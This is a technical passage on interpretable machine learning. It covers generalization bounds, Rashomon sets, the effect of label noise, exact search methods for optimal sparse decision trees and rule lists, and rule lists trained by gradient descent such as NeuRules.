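If there is always a test that is right 60 per cent of the time (γ = 0.1), the tree may need 115 levels to reach an error of 5 per cent. Even if there is always a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, the bound is 13 levels, and a tree of that depth can have 8,192 leaves.

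The assumption also fails on the eight-row table without column C, where no single test is better than guessing. It fails too when two identical examples have different labels, because if each has half the weight, every test is right exactly half the time. So the theorem, like Rivest's, does not cover noisy outcomes such as illness or re-arrest.

### Why small models carry over to new data

Suppose an algorithm does find a small tree with few training errors. The number of small trees limits how badly it can have overfitted. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that its error on *n* random examples differs from its true error rate by more than *t* with probability at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). If the algorithm chooses from a set *H* of models, the chance that any of them is so misleading is at most |*H*| times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for *t* gives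 a guarantee for all the models at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|training error − true error| ≤ √((ln|*H*| + ln(2/δ)) / (2*n*))

The number of trees with *L* leaves and *f* yes/no features is Catalan(*L* − 1) × *f*^(*L*−1) × 2^*L*. The three factors count the ways to arrange the branches, choose a feature for each branching point, and label the leaves. The Catalan numbers run 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on. For 8 leaves and 50 features, the product is 429 × 50⁷ × 2⁸, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ trees. The natural logarithm of this number is only 39, so with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 4.6 percentage points.

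| Leaves | Largest gap, 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.6 points | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 64 | 43.3 points | 13.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 54.7 points | 17.3 points |

The figures assume 50 features and δ = 0.05. They don't depend on how the algorithm searches, so they apply equally to an exhaustive search for the best eight-leaf tree and a greedy one. The same calculation for rule lists shows that with 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 6.2 points for 8 rules of at most two conditions, but the bound is 48 points for 500 such rules. Rivest's algorithm may return a long list, which would weaken the guarantee.

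The bound holds only if people fixed the features and cut-offs without looking at the labels, or if the count includes every cut-off the algorithm could have chosen. New examples must also come from the same source as the old ones, and Hoadley worried that this would not be true for credit scores. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large model need not overfit. Random forests have far more leaves than the bound could cover, yet they often predict well on new data.

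### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

A small gap is no use if the best eight-leaf tree is wrong 40 per cent of the time on old and new data alike. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that one can sometimes expect an accurate small model before searching for it. Let *F* be a set of models, *L*(*f*) the training error of a model *f*, and *f̂* the model with the lowest training error. For a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

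*R*(*F*, θ) = {*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f̂*) + θ}

The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models that belong to this set, |*R*(*F*, θ)| / |*F*|. For infinite sets of models, volumes replace the counts.

Suppose the simple models are a random sample from a larger class of complex ones. If the Rashomon ratio of the larger class is *r*, the probability that none of *m* simple models is in the Rashomon set is about (1 − *r*)^*m*. With a ratio of 1 per cent, 459 simple models are enough for a 99 per cent chance that at least one is in the set. Searching only the simple models then gives a training error close to the lowest true error in the larger class, and because there are few simple models, the result carries over to new data.

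This theorem uses a Rashomon set defined by errors on new examples, which nobody can observe. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the random sample is artificial.

They estimated the Rashomon ratio for each of 38 classification datasets by drawing 250,000 random trees of depth seven in each round of cross-validation, with a margin of 5 percentage points. They also trained five standard methods, ranging from logistic regression and CART to random forests. Wherever the ratio was large, the five methods had training accuracies within about 5 points of one another, and their test accuracies were within about 5 points of their training accuracies. The methods sometimes had similar accuracies when the ratio was small, too.

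But the ratios described as "large" here were 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent. At 10⁻³⁷ per cent, a random sample would need around 10³⁹ models to have a fair chance of including a good one, but there are fewer than 10¹⁷ trees with eight leaves and 50 features. The sampling theorem therefore cannot explain why simple methods did well on these datasets.

The ratios are so small mainly because the denominator includes every possible labelling of each tree's leaves. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, which can be labelled in 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) ways, and nearly all of these labellings are absurd. If only the best labelling of each tree counts as good, the ratio cannot exceed 3 × 10⁻³⁷ per cent. A ratio of 10⁻³⁷ per cent would then mean that about a third of the randomly drawn trees were nearly as good as the best model once their leaves were labelled from the data.

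On such a dataset it hardly matters which features a tree tests. Many features may carry the same information, which favours simple models, or the features may carry so little information that every model is close to the baseline. On Holte's hepatitis data, always predicting survival came within two points of C4.5's accuracy, so a margin of 5 points around C4.5's tree would have included a model that had learned nothing. The margin is also generous on easy data. On Breiman's breast cancer data, the single tree was only 3 points less accurate than the forest but made twice as many errors.

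A second theorem in the same paper does not rely on random sampling. It requires that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that models close to each other have similar losses. Under these conditions, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models. But the conditions already guarantee that the best complex model has a simple neighbour of similar accuracy, so the size of the set affects only how many accurate simple models there are, not whether one exists.

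Closeness is also a demanding requirement for small trees. Semenova and colleagues cite a standard result on approximating smooth functions by constants on *N* fixed pieces, much as a tree predicts a constant in each leaf. The guaranteed error is proportional to *N*^(−1/*m*) for *m* features, so halving it with 20 features takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many pieces. A tree whose pieces are fitted to the data can do much better if only a few features matter, but the theorem does not establish that this is true of a particular dataset.

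### The argument from noise

In her reply to Breiman, Rudin linked large Rashomon sets to noise. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the detailed argument. If each label is flipped at random with probability ρ, a model's measured error rate changes from *e* to *e* + ρ(1 − 2*e*). When ρ is 0.2, for example, an error rate of 10 per cent rises to 26 per cent. The variance of the model's loss, *e*(1 − *e*), rises from 0.09 to 0.19, which makes the training error a less reliable guide to performance on new data. Analysts notice the resulting overfitting in cross-validation and move to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best.

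The experiments support several of these steps. When Semenova and colleagues flipped labels in four real datasets, the gap between training and held-out accuracy grew for CART trees of a fixed depth, and cross-validation chose shallower trees. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the models became more complex. On 12 datasets, they flipped up to a quarter of the labels and used a program to list the whole Rashomon set of near-best trees of depth four. On average, the number of these trees rose with noise. Their predictions also differed more from one another on most datasets, but not on FICO or Bar.

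Part of that growth follows from the formula for the new error rate. Flipping labels multiplies the difference between two models' expected error rates by 1 − 2ρ. If ρ is 0.25, two models that were 10 points apart are now 5 points apart, so a margin of 5 points admits both. Whether this makes the simpler model acceptable depends on the kind of noise. If the outcome itself is partly random, as with re-arrest, the simpler model is 5 points worse at predicting it. If the noise comes from clerks entering the wrong diagnosis, the simpler model is still 10 points worse at recognising the disease, even though the difference measured on the flawed records is 5 points.

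The proof that shallower trees have a larger Rashomon ratio also needs a strong assumption. In each leaf of every tree in the Rashomon set, correctly classified training examples must outnumber misclassified ones by at least a fraction θ of the whole dataset. If a tree's error rate is *e*, these surpluses add up to a fraction 1 − 2*e* of the dataset, so the tree can have at most (1 − 2*e*)/θ leaves. With θ = 0.05 and an error rate of 30 per cent, the limit is eight leaves. Semenova and colleagues write that the assumption typically holds in practice, but with this θ it cannot hold for full trees of depth seven on any dataset. Noise also makes it harder to meet.

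Even a larger ratio would not show that a simpler class is accurate, because the ratio compares each model only with the best in its own class. A class containing only the two constant predictions, "always yes" and "always no", has a ratio of at least one half, however badly both predict. Evidence of accuracy has to come from cross-validation, which the experiment used to compare shallow CART trees with deeper ones. The comparison shows that noise harms a single deep tree. A random forest also reduces the harm from noise, by averaging many deep trees, so these results do not show that one small tree would match it.

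*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) states the conclusion more strongly, claiming that label noise forces the user to simplify even when a complex process generated the data. That is reasonable for a small dataset, but how far to simplify depends on the number of examples. In the table above, a 64-leaf tree with 100,000 examples has about the same gap as an 8-leaf tree with 10,000, with or without noise.

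The theorems about finding models and the arguments that they exist also differ in the kind of data they apply to. Rivest's algorithm and Kearns and Mansour's guarantee require noise-free labels, while Semenova and her co-authors expect simple models to do well where there is noise. A guarantee for noisy data requires an exhaustive search through models of limited size.

### Functions that no small tree can express

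Some classifiers have no small accurate tree. For example, the parity of *k* yes/no features is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise, so changing any one feature changes the answer. When all combinations of features are equally common, a leaf whose path omits any of the *k* features receives equal numbers of examples with parity 0 and parity 1, so its prediction is right only half the time. A tree that computes parity exactly must therefore test all *k* features on every path, which takes 2^*k* leaves.

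Allowing some errors barely reduces the size of tree needed. For *k* = 10, the exact tree has 1,024 leaves, and a tree with 100 leaves classifies at most 55 per cent of examples correctly. The eight-row table was a case of this with *k* = 2.

Parity is also a counterexample to the general form of the noise argument. If a tenth of the labels are flipped, the 1,024-leaf tree is still right 90 per cent of the time, while every tree less than ten tests deep is right half the time. If the sample contains every combination of feature values equally often, all these shallower trees have the same error. Their Rashomon ratio is then 1, the highest possible value, although none of them predicts better than chance. Real datasets seldom resemble parity, as the success of one-feature rules in Holte's experiments suggests, but this observation about the datasets people collect cannot replace a proof.

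Bressan and colleagues give a more general account of which classifiers trees can approximate. They start from a fixed classifier, such as a trained neural network, and a set of simple tests. They call the classifier approximable if, for any distribution of the data and any error rate above zero, some finite tree built from the tests matches it to within that error rate. They call it interpretable if the depth of that tree can also be bounded by a function of the error rate, the same for every distribution. They proved that, when the set of tests is simple in a standard technical sense, there are only three cases: the classifier is not approximable, it is approximable but not interpretable, or one constant depth is enough for every distribution and every error rate. So no interpretable classifier needs ever-deeper trees as the allowed error rate falls.

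One example is a disk in the plane, with points inside labelled 1 and points outside labelled 0. If every test is a vertical line, no tree can approximate the disk, because two points at different heights on the same vertical line always get the same label. If the tests may use any straight line, a tree can approximate the disk as closely as one likes, but it needs more and more lines as the data concentrates near the edge. If there is also a ring just outside the disk that contains no data, the boundary of a polygon fits inside the ring, and a tree of constant depth separates the classes perfectly.

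The proof of the constant depth starts from trees of some fixed depth, at least one of which does slightly better than guessing on any given distribution. For any finite set of points, a majority vote among a fixed number of these trees classifies every point correctly. One can turn the vote into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. The depths add, so the total depth is still constant, but the numbers of leaves multiply.

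A classifier can therefore be interpretable in this sense yet impossible for a person to read. With ten yes/no features, every classifier can be written as a tree at most ten tests deep, so parity belongs to the constant-depth case even though its tree has 1,024 leaves. Bressan and colleagues also do not consider how many examples or how much computing time are needed to find the trees.

In both examples, the size of the tree depends on which tests are available. Parity would need one test if the table had a column for whether the number of 1s is odd, and the disk would need one test if the data recorded each point's distance from the centre.

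## Experiments with exact search for the best small model

Greedy learners never revise an early split, and the guarantees for fast algorithms fail when labels are noisy. An exact search avoids both problems by covering every tree or rule list up to some size and returning one that minimizes a stated objective. These searches became practical for small models around 2017, so researchers can now measure how much accuracy greedy learning loses.

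### Errors plus a price per leaf

The objective has to state how much accuracy one more leaf is worth. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, use

objective = share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The user sets the penalty λ. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is justified only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of the training examples. With λ = 0.05, trees for the eight-row table score as follows.

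| Tree | Errors | Leaves | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0 of 8 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Greedy tree, starting with C | 0 of 8 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Single split on C | 2 of 8 | 2 | 0.35 |
| One leaf | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.55 |

No tree scores below 0.20. The tree that starts with A remains the best for any penalty below one eighth, and above that the single split on C is best. CART uses the same kind of penalty, but only to prune a tree that already starts with C.

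Some programs instead minimise errors within a fixed tree depth, which is easier but does not favour smaller trees. One such program, BinOCT, always fills every level of the tree. On an artificial dataset called Monk1, it returned a tree with two useless splits and 91 per cent accuracy, while OSDT, Hu and colleagues' program, reached 100 per cent.

### Ruling out trees without building them

OSDT uses branch and bound. It starts with a complete tree, such as CART's, and takes that tree's objective as the best value so far. It then grows partial trees and calculates a lower bound for each, a value that no completion of the partial tree can improve on. If the bound is no better than the best value so far, OSDT discards all the completions without evaluating them.

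Elaine Angelino and colleagues had applied the technique to rule lists in 2017, in a program called CORELS. It first collects candidate rules, usually with one or two conditions, and then searches for the best selection and order. A rule list grows only at its end, so later rules can't correct the mistakes made by the first few. The number of those mistakes is therefore a lower bound on the errors of any list that begins with the same rules. There are also fewer rule lists than trees. With 20 features, and rules that require one or two features to be present, there are about 1.9 billion lists of up to four rules, compared with the 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees up to four tests deep.

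OSDT builds partial trees, in which some leaves are fixed and the others can still be split. The basic lower bound on a partial tree's objective is the error in its fixed leaves plus λ for every leaf so far. Suppose OSDT has already found the tree with objective 0.20 for the eight-row table, and now considers a tree that tests C and fixes the leaf "C is 0, predict 0". This leaf misclassifies row 5, so the bound is 0.125 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.225. This is above 0.20, so OSDT can discard every tree that contains this leaf, however it splits the other leaf.

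Several further bounds make the search shorter:

- *Lookahead.* Any further split adds a leaf, so the program can add another λ before it compares the bound with the best value.
- *Number of leaves.* With a penalty of 0.05 and a best value of 0.20, a tree with four or more leaves cannot do better even if it makes no errors.
- *Support.* In an optimal tree, a split into two final leaves must correct at least a share λ of the examples and must receive at least 2λ of them. On data about 7,215 criminal defendants with λ = 0.005, this means correcting at least 37 people out of a group of at least 73.
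- *Identical examples.* When examples with the same features have different labels, every tree gets the minority wrong. These unavoidable errors count towards the bound even in leaves that are still open.

Hu and colleagues ran OSDT on seven datasets, with a limit of 30 minutes on a laptop. They switched the bounds off one at a time and found that the lookahead and identical-examples bounds mattered most, cutting the time to reach the best tree by a factor of at least 100. CART's trees were often optimal or close to it on the training data, but sometimes they were clearly worse, and before this nobody could tell which. With 12 features of the defendant data, OSDT found the best tree in the first 5 per cent of its running time and spent the rest proving that no other tree was better.

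### Storing the answers to smaller problems

The two groups that a test creates are separate problems. Let *E*(*D*, *d*) be the fewest errors that a tree of depth *d* can make on a group of examples *D*. Then

*E*(*D*, *d*) = the minimum over features *f* of *E*(*D* with *f* = 0, *d* − 1) + *E*(*D* with *f* = 1, *d* − 1)

and *E*(*D*, 0) is the number of examples in the smaller class. Demirović, Lukina and colleagues (2020), in *MurTree*, use a version of this formula that also limits the number of tests. The same groups keep recurring, since testing A and then B leads to the same four groups as testing B and then A. A program can store the answer for each group and look it up the next time, a method known as dynamic programming.

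DL8, from 2007, already did this for trees, and its successor DL8.5 added bounds. Suppose the best tree so far makes 40 errors, and a new first split leads to at least 25 errors on its left side. The new tree can then be better only if its right side makes fewer than 15. If the search finds no such subtree, it records that any subtree for the examples on the right makes at least 15 errors, which may save work when the same group of examples comes up again.

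*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) describes GOSDT, which identifies a group by the examples it contains rather than by the conditions that lead to it, as DL8.5 does. In the eight-row table, "A and B are both 1" and "B is 1 and C is 0" both select rows 7 and 8, so GOSDT solves that group only once. It also keeps upper and lower bounds for every unsolved group, and can abandon a split before it has finished either side. If the user stops it early, it reports how far its best tree could be from the optimum. It can optimise AUC and other measures as well as accuracy.

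MurTree's main addition is a fast routine for trees of depth two. The routine counts, for each class, how many examples have each feature and each pair of features. Among the four rows labelled 1 in the eight-row table, A is 1 in two, B is 1 in two, and both are 1 in none. By subtraction, two rows have only A, two have only B, and 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 have neither. Among the four rows labelled 0, all three counts are 2, so two rows have both features, two have neither, and none has only one. A tree that tests A and then B therefore has a single class in each of its four leaves and makes no errors. The program can calculate the errors of every depth-two tree from such counts without dividing the rows again. A search for a tree of depth four uses the routine on every group that remains after two tests.

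Demirović and colleagues report that MurTree was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier programs and could handle tens of thousands of examples.

### Rule sets from general-purpose solvers

Rule sets have no order and no branches, so researchers have mostly used general-purpose solvers to search for the best one. In 2018 Sanjeeb Dash, Oktay Günlük and Dennis Wei wrote the task as an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. Each possible rule has a variable that is 1 if the rule is in the set and 0 if not. The program minimises the number of positive examples that no rule covers plus the number of times a rule covers a negative example, within a limit on the total length of the rules.

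With 50 yes/no features there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible rules, because a rule can require each feature to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it. Column generation avoids listing them:

1. Start with a few rules and solve a relaxed version of the problem in which the variables may be fractions.
2. From the solution, calculate a price for each positive example, which is how much the objective would improve if a new rule covered it.
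3. Search for a new rule that covers positive examples worth more than the rule's own cost, meaning the negative examples it covers and a charge for its length.
4. Add the rule and repeat. When no such rule exists, choose the final set from the rules collected so far.

If the search in step 3 is exhaustive, the relaxed solution is also a lower bound for all possible rule sets, so the user knows how far the final set could be from the best. Dash and his co-authors compared their method with three others on 16 datasets, and it had the best trade-off between accuracy and size on eight of them.

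IMLI, which Bishwamittra Ghosh and Kuldeep Meel published in 2019, learns rules with a MaxSAT solver. Such a solver satisfies a set of compulsory logical statements while minimising the total weight of the optional statements it violates. In IMLI, the compulsory statements define what it means for a rule to cover an example. An optional statement is violated whenever an example is misclassified or a condition is included in the rules, so the weights determine the balance between accuracy and rule length. One formula for a large dataset would be too big to solve, so IMLI works through the data in batches, and for each new batch it adds optional statements that favour keeping the current rules. Ghosh and Meel report speed-ups of up to a thousandfold with no loss of accuracy. But solving one batch at a time does not prove that the final rules are the best for the whole dataset.

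### Guesses taken from a black-box ensemble

Numeric features are the main obstacle to exact search, because every possible cut-off becomes a yes/no feature. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) shorten the search by using a boosted ensemble of small trees, the same kind of model as XGBoost, to choose the cut-offs. They start with all the cut-offs the ensemble uses, then repeatedly remove the least important one and retrain until the ensemble's training performance falls. The exact search then considers only the remaining cut-offs.

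The ensemble also supplies guesses about the bounds. For each group of examples, the program treats the ensemble's error count as the minimum for any small tree, so it can reject a split without proving the true minimum. If a small tree could beat the ensemble on that group, the search may miss it. A third guess limits the depth. The theorem behind it shows that a depth of 11 is enough to match the complexity of ten trees of depth three, and a depth of 15 is enough for a hundred such trees. Trees that deep are far too large to read, and the experiments used limits of 2 to 5.

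McTavish and colleagues prove a bound on the training error of the optimal tree built from the reduced set of cut-offs. If a tree matches the retrained ensemble's predictions on the training data, the optimal tree's error exceeds the ensemble's by at most λ times the number of leaves in the matching tree minus the number in the optimal tree. With λ = 0.005, a matching tree with 30 leaves and an optimal tree with 10, the limit is 10 percentage points. If the matching tree needs 210 leaves, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore useful only when a fairly small tree can match the ensemble's predictions.

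An appendix to *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* uses re-arrest and credit-risk data to compare GOSDT, with all three guesses, to a commercial program for optimal trees. Test accuracy was similar, but GOSDT reached it sooner. The larger trees from the commercial program appeared to overfit.

Strictly, this method fails the condition that no black-box model serves as teacher. It departs from that condition less than the portfolio manager's trees do, because the search still scores every tree against the true labels and uses the ensemble only to narrow the choice. The ensemble learned from the same labels, so no person has added any knowledge. The result is evidence that labels are enough to find a readable tree, but not that one can find it without first training a black-box model.

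### Optimal and greedy trees on 180 datasets

Exact search guarantees a better objective on the training data, but it may not improve predictions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, cites several studies that found gains of a few percentage points on new data. Other studies found that optimal trees did worse than greedy ones. Many of these comparisons were flawed. Some did not tune the size of the optimal trees or tuned CART badly, and others compared small optimal trees with greedy trees of any size.

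Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough comparison, in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*. They compared greedy trees from CART with optimal trees from STreeD, an exact search program, on 180 two-class datasets, each with between 40 and 100,000 examples. They divided each numeric feature at ten cut-offs that split its values into groups of about equal size. They split each dataset into training and test data five times, and chose the size of both kinds of tree by cross-validation. With the same limit on depth, the optimal trees were more accurate on average.

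| Depth limit and datasets | Average gain in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Three, all datasets | 1.3 |
| Four, all datasets | 1.0 |
| Four, datasets with up to 250 examples | 0.2 (standard error 0.4) |
| Four, datasets with more than 250 examples | 1.6 (standard error 0.2) |

On the small datasets the gain could easily be chance. On the larger ones it is reliable but modest.

Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth four, though the difference was not statistically significant. Its trees were much larger. On electricity price data with 10,000 training examples, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred. With more data, CART kept improving on some datasets, but its largest trees grew to tens of thousands of nodes.

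These results partly settle the dispute between Breiman and Rudin. Rudin was right that CART's trees are often far larger than they need to be. But Breiman gave his B for prediction to trees of whatever size CART chose, and the best small trees only match those. An average gain from exact search would close the gap between his forest and the tree on diabetes, but would leave most of the gap on glass or digits. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ. The choice of datasets may also have favoured exact search, because van der Linden and colleagues excluded any with more than eight numeric features to keep running times manageable.

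Their experiments on artificial data show where greedy trees go wrong. When a random tree of depth three had generated the labels, both methods reached 100 per cent accuracy with enough examples, but CART used 11 leaves and the optimal tree used the correct eight. When CART was also limited to four levels, it never exceeded 98 per cent, because more data only led it to make the same wrong early splits more consistently. When the true class boundary was a sloping line, which no small tree can follow closely, unrestricted CART was more accurate than the optimal tree at low noise because it could approximate the line with many leaves.

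Critics had also suspected that exact search would overfit, since it tries so many more trees, and it did on small samples when van der Linden and colleagues left tree size untuned. When they tuned it by cross-validation, the optimal trees were at least as robust to noise as the greedy ones. On artificial data with randomly flipped labels, the optimal trees were consistently more accurate than CART, with or without a depth limit.

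Greedy and exact search also need different objectives. A greedy learner did 1.2 points better with Gini impurity than with plain error in these experiments, because many useful first splits do not immediately reduce the number of errors. For a complete tree, however, Gini impurity can fall while the number of errors stays the same. Suppose a leaf has eight examples, two of them misclassified. Splitting it into a pure leaf of four and an evenly mixed leaf of four still leaves two errors, but the impurity, weighted by the number of examples, falls from 3 to 2. Entropy would even favour this split over a leaf of eight with a single error. Exact search can find splits that reduce errors only after further splits, and it did best when it minimised errors directly.

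Checking a single prediction from a CART tree takes less work than the tree's size suggests, as with C4.5 in Holte's experiments. On the artificial data, examples passed through about the same number of tests on average in both kinds of tree, unless the data was very noisy.

### Depth, number of features and cut-offs

Exact search time grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, but much faster with depth and the number of features. In tests on artificial data, STreeD found optimal trees of depth four within minutes for 100,000 examples and 250 yes/no features. It ran for more than two hours with 300 features, and also with a million examples and 200 features. On 23 of the 180 real datasets, at least one way of tuning trees of depth five took more than two hours. For readable trees, the limit on features matters more than the limit on depth. With ten cut-offs per column, 250 yes/no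 features cover only 25 numeric columns.

Using fewer cut-offs can exclude the best tree. A common shortcut drops any cut-off between two neighbouring examples of the same class, but a cut that seems pointless by itself can be useful when a later test divides the groups again. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset with two numeric features on which the shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 per cent.

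Newer programs search the numeric values directly. Their main idea is that moving a cut-off past *m* examples changes the minimum number of errors by at most *m*, because only those examples go to a different subtree. Suppose the best tree that starts with "age below 30" makes 85 errors, and the search has already found another tree with 75. A nearby cut-off that sends six patients to the other side must still give at least 79 errors, so the program can skip it. Quant-BnB (2022) uses tighter bounds of a similar kind but cannot go beyond depth three, while ConTree (2025) uses looser bounds that are faster to calculate. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) extends ConTree's approach to find all the near-best trees.

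A small tree is limited by the kind of test it can use, even when every cut-off is available. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) tested several methods on artificial data whose true boundaries combined two or more features. ConTree's optimal trees of depth two reached 90.0 per cent test accuracy, compared with 87.3 per cent for CART at the same depth. CART reached 91.2 per cent when it could use four tests instead of three, so one extra greedy split improved accuracy more than finding the optimal depth-two tree did. The paper's own method, which allows tests on combinations of features, reached 98.1 per cent with two tests, though such tests are harder to read than a single-feature test such as "age below 30".

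Another way to save space is to let branches rejoin. The survey describes optimal decision diagrams, which resemble trees except that two paths can lead to the same next test. For the parity of ten features, a diagram needs only 19 tests, against 1,024 leaves in a tree, because paths at each level need to be separated only by whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

Combining exact and greedy search is much faster if the user doesn't need a proof of optimality. In 2025 Varun Babbar and colleagues published SPLIT, which searches the upper levels of the tree exactly and completes the lower ones greedily. Their faster variant, LicketySPLIT, tries every possible first split, completes the tree greedily on both sides, and keeps the split with the best result. It then repeats this within each of the two groups. On the eight-row table this finds a four-leaf tree, because a greedy learner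 makes no further mistakes after a first test on A or B. LicketySPLIT could still fail on the parity of three features hidden among many others, because even after the right first test, the label would depend on the parity of the remaining two, and testing either one alone would bring no gain.

### Listing every near-best tree

More than one tree can be optimal. For the eight-row table, three trees have an objective of 0.20. One tests A and then B, another tests B and then A, and the third is the four-leaf tree that also uses C and misclassifies the two missing combinations. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that two exact programs can return different trees from the same data, and that a tree that is optimal on the training data may not predict best on new data.

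A single mislabelled record can determine which tree is optimal. Suppose a new example has A, B and C all equal to 1, and a clerk enters its label as 1 instead of 0. The third tree becomes the only optimal one, and the reader sees a rule about C that has nothing to do with how the labels arose. Exact search does not remove this instability, but it can show its extent by listing the whole Rashomon set.

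TreeFARMS (2022) was the first program to list every tree whose objective is within a chosen margin of the best. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, say there may be more than 10¹² such trees with only ten features and a depth of four. Since TreeFARMS does not produce the trees in order of quality, a user who stops it early may miss the best ones.

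Arslan and colleagues' program, SORTD, lists the best trees first. For each group of examples, it keeps a sorted list of subtrees, which it extends only when necessary. If the two best subtrees on the left of a split have objectives of 0.10 and 0.40, and those on the right have 0.10 and 0.32, the best combined tree has an objective of 0.20. The next candidates have objectives of 0.42, using the second subtree on the right, and 0.50, using the second on the left. SORTD returns the tree with 0.42 next and keeps the other for later. In Arslan and colleagues' tests, SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

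PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, does not guarantee a complete list. It uses a modified version of LicketySPLIT to estimate what each split can achieve, and discards the split if the estimate is outside the margin. It therefore misses a good tree when the estimate is too pessimistic. In the experiments, PRAXIS recovered almost the whole set in a small fraction of the time the exact programs took. Its running time per listed tree grows as a fixed power of the number of features and the depth, whereas for exact programs it can grow exponentially.

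All these programs need yes/no features, and some users allow only three cut-offs per numeric column. The ArborEnum experiments of Heile and colleagues show that such coarse cut-offs can exclude much of the Rashomon set, the set of near-best trees. They also missed features that were important in the excluded trees and made the near-best trees appear to agree on individual cases more than they do. ArborEnum can list the set exactly on many datasets, and its approximate version had a median speed-up of 270 times.

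For a person whose loan depends on the tree, this disagreement matters more than a percentage point of average accuracy. Two trees can have the same objective value and be similarly small, yet one refuses the loan and the other grants it. Someone who sees only one of them can't tell that the other exists. With the full list of near-best trees, a bank can check how many agree about an applicant, and a doctor can reject those that make no medical sense. Their final choice then depends on their judgement as well as on the labels.

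## Experiments with rules trained by gradient descent or evolution

Exact search slows down sharply as the number of features grows, and most exact programs need someone to choose the cut-offs first. Neural networks avoid both problems because they learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each of the model's numbers would affect the error, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Several groups have tried to train rules this way, and others have used evolution, which needs no gradient.

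### Why rules have no useful gradient

Suppose a rule predicts a stroke for patients over 60. Raising the cut-off to 60.1 changes no prediction unless some patient's age lies between the two values. If one does, the number of errors jumps. Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, but here the slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Adding a condition to a rule or swapping two rules causes the same difficulty, because neither change can be made in small steps.

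The usual solution is to train a soft version of the rules and harden it afterwards. In the soft version, a condition has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. The simplest soft AND multiplies the values, so conditions at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The matching soft OR gives 1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.8) = 0.98. Multiplication works badly for long rules because twenty conditions at 0.8 give about 0.01, and the gradient almost vanishes. During training, the program lowers a number called the temperature, which controls how soft the conditions are, and then rounds every condition to true or false.

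### NeuRules: learning cut-offs, conditions and order together

NeuRules, which Xu, Walter and Vreeken introduced in *Neural Rule Lists* (2025), learns a whole rule list in this way. For a feature value *x*, limits *a* and *b* and temperature *t*, the soft version of "*x* is between *a* and *b*" is

condition = 1 / (1 + e^((*a* − *x*)/*t*) + e^((*x* − *b*)/*t*))

Without an upper limit, the last term disappears. Each condition *c* in a rule has a weight *w*, and the soft AND is a weighted harmonic mean:

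rule = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …) / (*w*₁/*c*₁ + *w*₂/*c*₂ + …)

If a condition is close to 0, its term in the denominator is very large, so the whole rule is close to 0. A weight of 0 removes the condition from the rule.

The example rule is "over 60 and a smoker", with both weights equal to 1. Rescaling age so that 20 becomes 0 and 100 becomes 1 puts the cut-off at 0.5 and a patient aged 68 at 0.6. Smoking is 1 or 0, with a lower limit of 0.5. The temperatures below are those at which NeuRules starts and ends training.

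| Patient aged 68 | Temperature | Over 60 | Smoker | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Smoker | 0.05 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Smoker | hardened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-smoker | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Non-smoker | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Non-smoker | hardened | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the higher temperature, raising the cut-off from 60 to 61 lowers the rule's value for the smoker from 0.744 to 0.733, which gives the slope that the hard rule lacked.

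If one condition is exactly 0, the harmonic mean is 0 for any positive weight on that condition, so training gets no signal to drop it. NeuRules therefore adds a small slack to the formula. With a slack of 0.001 and every other condition true, the rule's value becomes 0.001/(0.001 + *w*), where *w* is the false condition's weight. The value is about 0.001 for a weight of 1 and 0.09 for a weight of 0.01. If the rule should cover the training example, lowering the weight now reduces the error, so training can gradually remove the condition.

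To learn the order, NeuRules gives each rule a priority and multiplies it by the rule's soft value. A softmax turns these products into weights that add up to 1, and the prediction is the weighted average of the rules' predictions. If two rules apply fully and have priorities of 3 and 2, the first gets 73 per cent of the weight at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.9 per cent at 0.1, the final temperature for this part of the model. Random noise during training gives lower-priority rules a chance to improve. A penalty discourages rules that decide very few examples or nearly all of them.

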